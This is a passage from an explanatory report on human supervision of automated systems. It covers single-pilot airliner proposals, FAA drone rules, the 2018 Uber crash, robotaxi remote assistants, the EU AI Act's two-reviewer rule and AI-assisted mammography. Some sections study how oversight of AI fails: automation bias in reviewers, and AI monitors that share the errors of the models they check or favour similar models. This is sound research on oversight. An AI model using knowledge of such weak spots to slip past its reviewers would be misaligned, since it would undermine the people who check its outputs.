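| Notice that the other pilot is ill or asleep | No | In some cases | No |
| Land if the other pilot collapses | No | Yes | After waking |
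| Question a bad decision | No | No | After waking and catching up |

The last task is most often missing, and it matters even on flights where the pilot is healthy and everything works. An organisation that replaces a second supervisor with software should list the second supervisor's tasks in the same way. Software that raises an alarm when the remaining supervisor stops responding does not catch that supervisor's mistakes.

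### The campaign over crew size

EASA's researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, along with associations of airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers, about reducing the crew. But EASA kept the project out of public conferences because the subject is sensitive for the industry, according to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025).

In a 2022 presentation summarised by Rutten and colleagues, Airbus said it wanted eMCO aircraft to deal with an incapacitated or drowsy pilot, reduce workload, help with system failures and limit the effects of mistakes, while preserving the pilot's role. These aims address most of the problems that EASA later named. The disagreement is over whether manufacturers can achieve them, and manufacturers have not published enough detail for outsiders to judge.

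Pilots' unions oppose the idea entirely. ALPA and the international pilots' federation lead a campaign called Safety Starts with 2, which the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined in December 2026. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* says this is the first time that flight attendants, ground staff, engineers and controllers have united with pilots on the issue. Unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers had voted in October 2024 to oppose eMCO and any later reduction in crew.

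The unions argue that a lone pilot would have no backup, and they regard eMCO as a way to cut costs at passengers' expense. The ITF says it supports automation that helps two pilots, which is close to EASA's current plan.

Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate. The unions also fought the change from three crew members to two, and the rise in accidents they feared did not happen. Their present case is stronger because it concerns the last person who can check the pilot or take over, and EASA's research supports several of their objections. But the research supports keeping two pilots only until someone demonstrates a safe alternative, not ruling out smaller crews whatever future evidence shows, as the unions demand.

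## Supervisors of drones and driverless cars

Airlines still need two pilots to supervise one aircraft, but companies that run drones and driverless taxis want one person to supervise many machines. US regulators have proposed letting people without a pilot's licence oversee drones, but would still limit their hours. Uber had cut the number of people in each self-driving test car from two to one before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

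### Two new jobs in place of the pilot

Most US drone pilots must keep their aircraft in sight, and companies that want to fly farther need a waiver or exemption. Pilot Institute, a training company, describes a pipeline operator that needed 20 separate waivers for its inspections. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, to replace this system. The proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), covers uses such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying land. The drones would generally fly below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds.

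Part 108 would divide a pilot's responsibilities between two people, and the company would choose both.

- The **operations supervisor** would have final authority over the safety and security of all the company's drones. This resembles the authority of a pilot in command, but covers a whole fleet, and the supervisor need not be watching any particular flight.
- The **flight coordinator** would oversee individual flights and intervene if necessary. Coordinators could use buttons or a touchscreen to change a drone's speed, height or heading, but could not steer it with a joystick.

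A company would need a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required one. If the FAA accepted a design without that requirement, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it (DroneXL, 2025).

Neither job would require a pilot certificate or an FAA medical certificate. The company would have to ensure that its supervisor was qualified by training, experience or other expertise. Coordinators would need five hours' experience with the same make and model in the previous 12 months. The Transportation Security Administration would check the backgrounds of supervisors and coordinators.

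The FAA's reason is that automation would do most of what pilots do now. It argues in the proposal that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safety. It also proposes to move some legal responsibility from individuals to companies, since a coordinator would have little direct control. That would reduce the risk of a coordinator being blamed for a failure that only the company or manufacturer could have prevented.

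### How many drones one person could watch

Part 108 would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more drones than they could manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025). It would not set a single limit on the number of drones per coordinator, but the manufacturer would have to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its instructions.

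The FAA would also cap the fleets of companies with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval. A company could have up to 100 delivery drones, 25 survey drones or 10 agricultural drones. These caps don't determine how many people must watch the fleet. Companies with an operating certificate, which involves closer FAA scrutiny, would often have no such cap.

The number of drones one person can supervise depends more on emergencies than on normal conditions. Suppose a coordinator watches 20 delivery drones and each needs two minutes of attention an hour. That takes 40 minutes, so the coordinator has time to spare. But if a storm forces every drone to divert within five minutes, and each diversion takes the coordinator 30 seconds, only ten can be diverted in time. The company would need a second coordinator, fewer drones in the air or software that diverts them without help.

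This is close to how regulators set the minimum flight crew of an airliner, but the manufacturer would choose the ratio and would profit from a high one. Its tests would therefore have to include several drones needing help at once, because a trial on a calm day would make almost any ratio look safe.

### Fourteen hours at a screen

The FAA would limit the hours of both supervisors and coordinators under section 108.330. Pilot Institute lists four requirements:

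- no more than 14 hours of duty a day
- no more than 50 hours a week
- ten consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period
- at least one day off a week.

A drone coordinator could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, enough for three 14-hour days and one eight-hour day. The weekly cap is ten hours lower than the one for US airline pilots, and the daily cap matches the longest limit for a two-pilot crew. But a coordinator could work 14 hours even when starting at 01:00, five hours more than an airline pilot could.

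None of the four limits would require breaks from watching, although attention can decline within the first half hour. A company could keep one person at a screen all day and still comply, as long as that person had enough time off afterwards. The FAA has kept the part of the pilots' rules that is easiest to copy but left out the adjustment for the body clock, which matters just as much to someone working at a desk at 04:00.

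### Objections, and where the rule stands

Pilot Institute objected to the lack of a certificate for flight coordinators. According to DroneXL (2025), it compared them with aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground and need a certificate and 200 hours of training. It wants coordinators to hold the existing remote pilot certificate with an added rating for autonomous flights. Pilot Institute sells courses to drone pilots, so it would probably gain from such a requirement, but the comparison is fair because the FAA tests dispatchers' knowledge even though they don't touch the controls either.

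Drone operators raised almost the opposite concern. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups warned that the proposal would effectively rule out direct control by a pilot, even as an option. A pilot flying by hand might save a drone whose software had failed in an unexpected way. But someone who rarely flew by hand would be out of practice, and could not watch 19 other drones while flying one. Manual control is therefore more useful for a company that assigns one trained person to each aircraft than for a large delivery fleet.

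Pilots of crewed aircraft object to a change that would give drones right of way in many places over aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, argues that this shifts the burden of avoiding a collision onto the people in the air. A coordinator in an office can't watch the sky for a small plane, so if the drone's equipment can't detect it, only the plane's pilot can prevent a collision.

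The FAA received more than a million comments by the October 2025 deadline, and in January 2026 it asked for further comments on right of way and electronic detection. Congress had told the agency to finish the rule by 7 December 2026. By 30 November, the White House had been reviewing the rule for 143 days, according to *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on 3 December. The final rule may change any of the figures above.

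### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

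Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one at the wheel watched the road, while the one in the passenger seat watched the system on a computer and logged what it did. Uber then simplified the logging and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel.

The sequence below comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

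| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2–2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies the object as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
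| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms.

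Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off when its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with both systems active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The remaining safeguard was the operator. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that she told investigators she had been monitoring the driving system, not looking at her phone. But later evidence showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme, and the camera inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put it. She looked up about one second before impact.

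That was too late. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, so she would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.9 seconds before the collision. Uber was relying on her to notice a danger that its own software had missed, and the system's first alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late to be useful.

### What investigators blamed

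The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also held Uber responsible for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

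Uber's managers rarely checked recordings from the cameras inside its cars. The NTSB found that removing the second operator made this lack of oversight worse, because it gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a layer of protection. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and installed a system that monitored the operator and raised an alert if their attention wandered. Uber made these changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the second operator contributed to safety.

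### Would a second operator have saved Herzberg?

A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg and shouted, or told the driver to put the phone away. The driver might also never have started the programme with someone beside her. This last effect is probably the most important, because it doesn't depend on the colleague looking up at the right moment.

A passenger's shout might have come too late to prevent the crash. Unlike a first officer, a passenger has no controls, so the driver would have had to hear the warning, look up and understand it before braking. If that took three seconds instead of 1.5, the passenger would have had to shout about 4.4 seconds before impact, only 1.2 seconds after radar detected Herzberg. Uber's second operators had spent part of their time looking at a computer.

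One crash can't show how much safer two operators are than one. That would require comparing crashes or missed hazards per mile in cars with one and two operators, on similar roads and with the same software. The laboratory evidence on social loafing also gives reason to doubt that a second watcher doubles the protection. The case does show that when Uber removed the second operator, it replaced the logging but not the companionship, the extra pair of eyes or the reason to stay off the phone.

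In November 2019 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. The UK government's code of practice for trials suggests limiting how long a test driver works in each session and each day. A company that already pays for two people in a car could have them swap seats every half hour, so that each gets regular breaks from watching the road.

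### Remote help is not remote driving

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, but people in an office can help it. What they do varies greatly.

A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance, using live video. The German company Vay uses remote drivers to deliver empty rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves. Each remote driver controls one car at a time and must watch the road continuously. They also depend on the connection. If the video arrives a quarter of a second late, a car moving at 30 mph has travelled 3.4 metres by the time the driver sees the image.

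A remote assistant helps when a driverless car's software can't resolve a situation. For example, a taxi might reach a street partly blocked by a fire engine and be unable to determine whether the road is closed. It slows or stops and sends its camera images to an assistant, who might tell it that the road is open or suggest a path around the engine. The car's software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, describes its system this way.

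One assistant can serve many cars because each car needs help only occasionally. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That is one for about every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2–4% of the time.

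Based on Cruise's figures, if 20 cars each need help 3% of the time, one assistant is busy for roughly 60% of a shift. But if requests are independent, two or more cars will need help at once about 12% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. Waits are less common if ten assistants share 200 cars, because more than ten cars will need help at once only about 4% of the time.

A single event can cause many cars to request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm. So many requests arrived together that a backlog built up, and stationary cars added to the congestion. The company has to have enough staff for surges like this, so it can't set staffing from the average request rate alone.

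A more basic limit of remote assistance is that an assistant normally helps when the car requests it, which does little about mistakes the car doesn't detect. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, misclassified the collision, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. This happened within seconds, too fast for a remote assistant to understand the scene, however many assistants were on duty. Only better software or someone in the car with a brake could have helped.

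### What regulators require of remote staff

Regulators have set qualifications for remote operators more readily than limits on how many vehicles each may supervise. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing require remote operators to hold the right class of driving licence and complete the company's training. The company must also keep a communication link with each car. The rules don't cap the number of cars per operator.

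Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch the system off. The 2022 regulations under that law require qualifications including a technical one, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. One supervisor can look after several vehicles. The car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly.

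Chinese transport ministry guidance from December 2023 calls for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for journeys with no driver on board, but leaves most of the detail to later regulations.

| | People | Systems per person | Qualification | Hours | Time to intervene |
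|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner | Two pilots | Two people for one aircraft | Airline pilot certificate and type rating | 9–14 hours' duty, depending on start time and flights | Seconds near the ground, often minutes in cruise |
| Drone under proposed Part 108 | One coordinator, if the manufacturer requires one | As many as they can safely handle | Company training and five hours on the model | 14 a day, 50 a week | Depends on the drone's automation |
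| Uber test car, March 2018 | One operator | One | Driving licence and company training | Set by Uber | About three seconds in the Tempe crash |
| Waymo taxi, February 2026 | Shared pool of assistants | About 43 cars | Driving licence and company training | Set by the employer | Usually as long as the car can safely wait |
| German driverless vehicle | One technical supervisor | No fixed number | Technical qualification and driving licence | General working-time law | Car must first be able to stop safely |

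The last column explains much of the variation in the others. Uber's operator had to react within seconds, so she had to watch one car continuously. A Waymo assistant can serve dozens because a car that needs help can usually stop and wait. But a waiting taxi can block an ambulance, and a drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. A company should therefore test how safely its systems wait, including many at once, before it assigns more of them to each person.

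## Requiring a second reviewer for AI decisions

Regulators of drones and driverless cars have mostly avoided fixing how many people must supervise each machine. The EU, however, requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications made by AI before an organisation acts on them.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which a system tries to identify someone by comparing, for example, their face with a database. Suppose a football stadium's camera system compares every visitor with photographs of banned fans and reports a match. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the stadium could not use the match to turn the visitor away until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks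 whether travellers match their own passports.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from the rule if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could exempt many of the systems the rule would otherwise cover, because AESIA (2025), Spain's AI regulator, lists border control as a common use of biometric identification. Police and border guards sometimes have to act within seconds, which is a reason for flexibility. But the exception also permits weaker protection where mistakes can do the most harm. A mistaken match by police or border guards can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, while one at a football stadium might only make a fan miss a game.

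EU legislators justified the two-reviewer rule in *Recital 73* of the AI Act's introductory text on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. This explains why a mistake is serious, but not why two reviewers are the right number, or why one is enough when an AI system wrongly recommends refusing someone a benefit.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal analysis from In Principle, identifies Article 14(5) as the only provision in the Act that expressly requires people to check each output. For other high-risk systems, lawyers have to infer an organisation's duty to use human oversight from its duties to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign competent people. The analysis concludes that the duty exists, but calls the lack of an explicit duty an "essential defect".

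The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private stadium that installed its cameras in November 2027 and never significantly changed their design could therefore avoid the rule indefinitely.

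### Separate checks of the same information

The Act requires two separate checks, but not that the two people use separate information. According to *Recital 73*, both can work for the same organisation, one can be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of their checks may be sufficient. Two stadium employees could look at the same blurred image and the same "94% match" and click "confirm" a few seconds apart. Article 14(5) doesn't expressly stop the second from seeing the first one's answer. Airline pilots, by contrast, each have their own instruments and compare them, because one set may be wrong.

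The difference matters because some false matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose the stadium's system wrongly matches 50 of its 50,000 visitors, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. With one reviewer, the stadium would turn away five innocent people. With two reviewers whose mistakes were independent, it would turn away one every two games. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, it would turn away nearly three per game. A high correlation is plausible, since the system picks out people who resemble someone on the list, and a close resemblance can fool both reviewers.

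The stadium could hide the system's score and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer, or give the second reviewer a different photograph. Having a steward ask the visitor for identification would work even better, because the name on the card doesn't depend on the visitor's face.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, criticised the draft of Article 14(5) for requiring only two people. Groups can make better decisions than individuals because members' errors partly cancel out, but two people are almost always too few for this. Laux would therefore add a third if the aim was greater competence. Whether a third reviewer would help depends on whether accepting a false match or rejecting a true one matters more. The table assumes that each reviewer independently misjudges 20% of false matches and 20% of true ones.

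| Rule | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two reviewers must both confirm | 4% | 36% |
| Majority of three decides | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer mistakes overall than two who must both agree, if true and false matches are equally common. But legislators were worried about acting on false matches, and the pair prevents more of those, although it also lets in more banned fans. Laux suggests the rule may also be meant to guard against a reviewer with bad motives. Two people serve that purpose well because a dishonest reviewer would need the other's cooperation.

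### Two radiologists for every mammogram

The evidence about second reviewers is much better in breast screening than in biometric identification. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion or an arbitrator for a decision.

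In double reading, one radiologist who suspects cancer can trigger a closer look, so the practice mainly reduces the number of missed cancers. The consensus discussion limits the number of healthy women called back. Under Article 14(5), by contrast, one reviewer who doubts a biometric match can stop any action based on it.

Double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70–72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also takes twice as much reading time, and some countries are short of radiologists, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to AI.

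### What the Swedish trial found

MASAI, run by Lund University, was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In both groups, radiologists discussed suspicious scans at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall a woman, so the software never made the final decision.

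*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines these results with detection and workload figures from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

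| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" because the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its preset standard for accepting AI-supported reading as no worse, which was to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

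The increase in cancers found at screening is statistically much stronger than the fall in interval cancers, but its benefit is less certain. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would be unnecessary. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

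The MASAI trial is good evidence that a screening programme can stop using two radiologists on every scan without missing more cancers. It isn't evidence that the programme could do without radiologists, because at least one read every scan. The 44% cut in readings leaves an average of about 1.1 per scan instead of two. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's risk scores and how much from its marks on the images.

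In this design, a single software error can weaken both remaining safeguards. If the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the scan loses its second reader, and the one radiologist who sees it may have no mark to follow. In MASAI, the gains at least made up for any such cases, but a bank or hospital using a different system couldn't assume the same. It could check by sending a random sample of low-risk cases to a second reviewer and counting what the first had missed.

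### When the AI is the second reader

Other researchers have replaced the second radiologist entirely with AI. This saves less work than it might seem, because someone still has to resolve the cases where the radiologist's reading differs from the software's result.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* replaced one of the two original readers with AI in past screening records. Radiologists' readings before arbitration fell by 46% and arbitration readings rose by 60%, but total reading time still fell by 32%. The totals imply that the researchers counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, so the saving would be smaller in a clinic where arbitration took longer. The cancer detection rate rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 at sites that sent every possible recall to arbitration. But the combination of human and AI missed 40 cancers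 that the two original readers had found.

Past records can't show how arbitrators would respond to an AI's assessment. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this by having 22 readers work through cases, including arbitration. Sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 15 "somewhat trusted" the tool and only one trusted it more than moderately. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

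Mild distrust of the AI may be useful in an arbitrator, but too much would lead them to dismiss its correct warnings. The number of disagreements also determines how many radiologists a clinic needs, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes real data on this as scarce.

### Showing the reviewer the AI's answer

The easiest way to add a second check is to show a person the AI's answer and ask whether it is right. Its weakness is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion they saw was wrong.

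*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, describes two further studies with similar findings. In an eye-tracking study, readers were less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. In the other study, a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. The second result is a problem for the EU's approach, which relies heavily on making overseers aware of automation bias. According to the review, the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary practice.

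People can also trust an algorithm too little. Laux describes research in which both experts and lay people preferred human predictions even after seeing that an algorithm was more accurate. A reviewer can fail by accepting the AI's mistakes or by overturning its correct answers, so an employer needs to measure both kinds of error.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes removes 25. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, they add about 29 mistakes. The total rises from 50 to about 54, although a manager who counted only the corrections would think the reviewer was doing well.

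### Asking the reviewer to judge first

A reviewer who writes down a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't be anchored by it. This procedure is closer to a true second reading, and it records how often the person and the system disagree.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader, and any scan it scored above a set risk level went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than the usual two radiologists. Part of the improvement may have come simply from adding a reader, so the study can't show how much the radiologists gained from judging before they saw the AI's result.

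Psychological research gives the idea some indirect support. Logg and colleagues, whom Laux cites, found in 2019 that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* also favours having doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as a concept that has not been shown to improve patients' outcomes.

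Having a second reviewer decide independently is expensive, because that person needs the whole file and as much time as if there were no AI. If a loan application takes 30 minutes to assess, the reviewer would still spend 30 minutes on it, and the lender would save nothing by using AI on that case. The lender could reserve independent review for refusals, large loans and a random sample of the rest.

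Even if reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, many may change their own afterwards to avoid an argument if they can do so quietly. The lender should keep both the reviewer's original answer and the AI's, and send disagreements to a third person, much as screening programmes use arbitration.

### Using a second AI model

A second AI model doesn't tire and can check every case in seconds. It can't satisfy Article 14(5), which requires two natural persons, but an organisation could use one wherever the law doesn't require the second reviewer to be human. Its usefulness depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

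*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

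The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model will miss the first one's mistake. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of those are the same questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the 40, they agree on 24 wrong answers. They disagree on another 136 questions, which a person can examine. If the person resolves those disagreements correctly, the second model cuts unnoticed mistakes from 100 to 24. Had the models' errors been independent and random, only about three would have gone unnoticed.

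A second model is therefore useful for screening decisions but poorly suited to making the final one. It may also be biased when it judges another model's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models grading other models' answers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so an organisation should test how often its own models make the same mistakes by giving them cases with known answers, as it would with two people.

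Software may share fewer of a person's errors than a second person would. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one mammography program correctly classified about half of interval cancers, which by definition radiologists had not caught at screening. Flagging these cancers in old images is easier than preventing them in practice, because the program also flags healthy women. Still, the result helps explain why a person and a machine can work well together as reviewers.

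| Second checker | Time needed | Main risk | Counts towards Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's answer | Low | Follows the AI's mistakes | Yes |
| Person who judges first | High | Gives way after seeing the AI's answer | Yes |
| Second AI model | Very low | Makes the same mistakes as the first | No |

For decisions that can wait an hour or more, the evidence favours combining a second model with a human reviewer. The second model could check everything, and a person who hasn't seen either model's answer could judge the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Without the sample, nobody would find the mistakes that both models made.

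### Reviewers before and after the decision

All three kinds of checker act before the organisation does. Laux calls them first-degree overseers because they can change the original decision. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, for example, moderators decide whether to remove certain posts, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. A second moderator would be another first-degree overseer and would not replace the appeal.

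Laux argues that overseers in either position can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and proposes six principles for designing institutions that expect such failures:

- **Justification.** The organisation should show that its overseers can do the job, preferably through tests.
- **Periodic mandates.** Auditors should rotate, so that they don't become dependent on one client.
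- **Collective decisions.** More than one person should decide.
- **Limited powers.** No oversight body should be free from checks by others.
- **Accountability.** People affected by a decision should be able to challenge it.
- **Transparency.** The public should be able to see how oversight works and how well it performs.

A second reviewer directly serves only one of these six principles, and the principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who rotates every two years is harder to capture but may leave just as they begin to understand the system. Laux doesn't claim to have tested the principles, and their expected effects on competence are less certain than those on incentives.

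Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by what people look at instead of when they act. Real-time overseers check individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Suppose the stadium's system produces most of its false matches among visitors from one ethnic group. The two reviewers might correctly reject every one of those matches and never notice the pattern. Someone who examined a month of results could see it and have the supplier fix the system, which would spare those visitors repeated suspicion.

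Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success. A person may be able to take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or, hardest of all, work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's job, but the trial gives reason not to assume that a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone.

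### Whether required reviewers make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Green's more serious objection is that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty systems. For example, a city might buy a tool that wrongly accuses many people of benefit fraud and reassure critics that a caseworker reviews every accusation, even though the caseworker has three minutes per file and almost always agrees with the tool. Without the promise of human review, the city might not have been able to buy it.

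Adding a second caseworker with the same three minutes would add more reassurance than protection. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before it starts.

One reply is that Green generalises too much. Laux notes that researchers still dispute how strong automation bias and its opposite are, and argues that the answer depends on the system and the people overseeing it. MASAI supports this, since radiologists working with AI did at least as well as two working without it. But the Swedish researchers learned this from a trial of more than 100,000 women, which is much closer to Green's demand for evidence than to a simple requirement for a reviewer.

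Another reply is that human review has a purpose besides accuracy. Laux sees it as essentially a way to keep people in control of technology, and someone wrongly accused of fraud needs a person who can listen and reverse the decision. This is a good reason to provide an appeal, but it offers little support for review by a caseworker who has three minutes and only nominal control.

Laux largely accepts Green's call for evidence but sees a limit to it. Testers can count how many injuries or missed cancers an overseer prevents, but they can't measure whether an overseer makes decisions fairer until people agree on what fairness means. The tests that are possible are still worth running. A city could at least measure how often its caseworkers clear people the tool has wrongly flagged.

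The objection is therefore strong against a rule that only requires reviewers, but much weaker if the rule also requires proof that they help. Article 14(5) is the first kind, since it sets no limit on how many false matches the two people may confirm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the stadium had two trained reviewers and a log of their clicks. In an experiment, the inspector would give the reviewers known false matches and count how many they approved.

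AESIA recommends a modest version of such an experiment. Suppliers would build in a "forced error" mode that produced wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to see whether the doctor noticed. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. But reviewers who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. Airports avoid both problems with their fake weapon images. The stadium could plant false matches in the same way, as long as the software removed each one before a steward approached anybody.

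## Hours, caseload and pace for people who supervise AI

Duty limits restrict how long pilots work, but not how fast. For people who review AI decisions, pace can be the bigger problem, because an employer can give a well-rested reviewer only a few seconds for each case. US law already limits the caseload of some people who review AI output, the laboratory staff who examine cervical cells. Caseload limits are less useful for people who supervise AI agents, because agents can act faster than anyone can check them.

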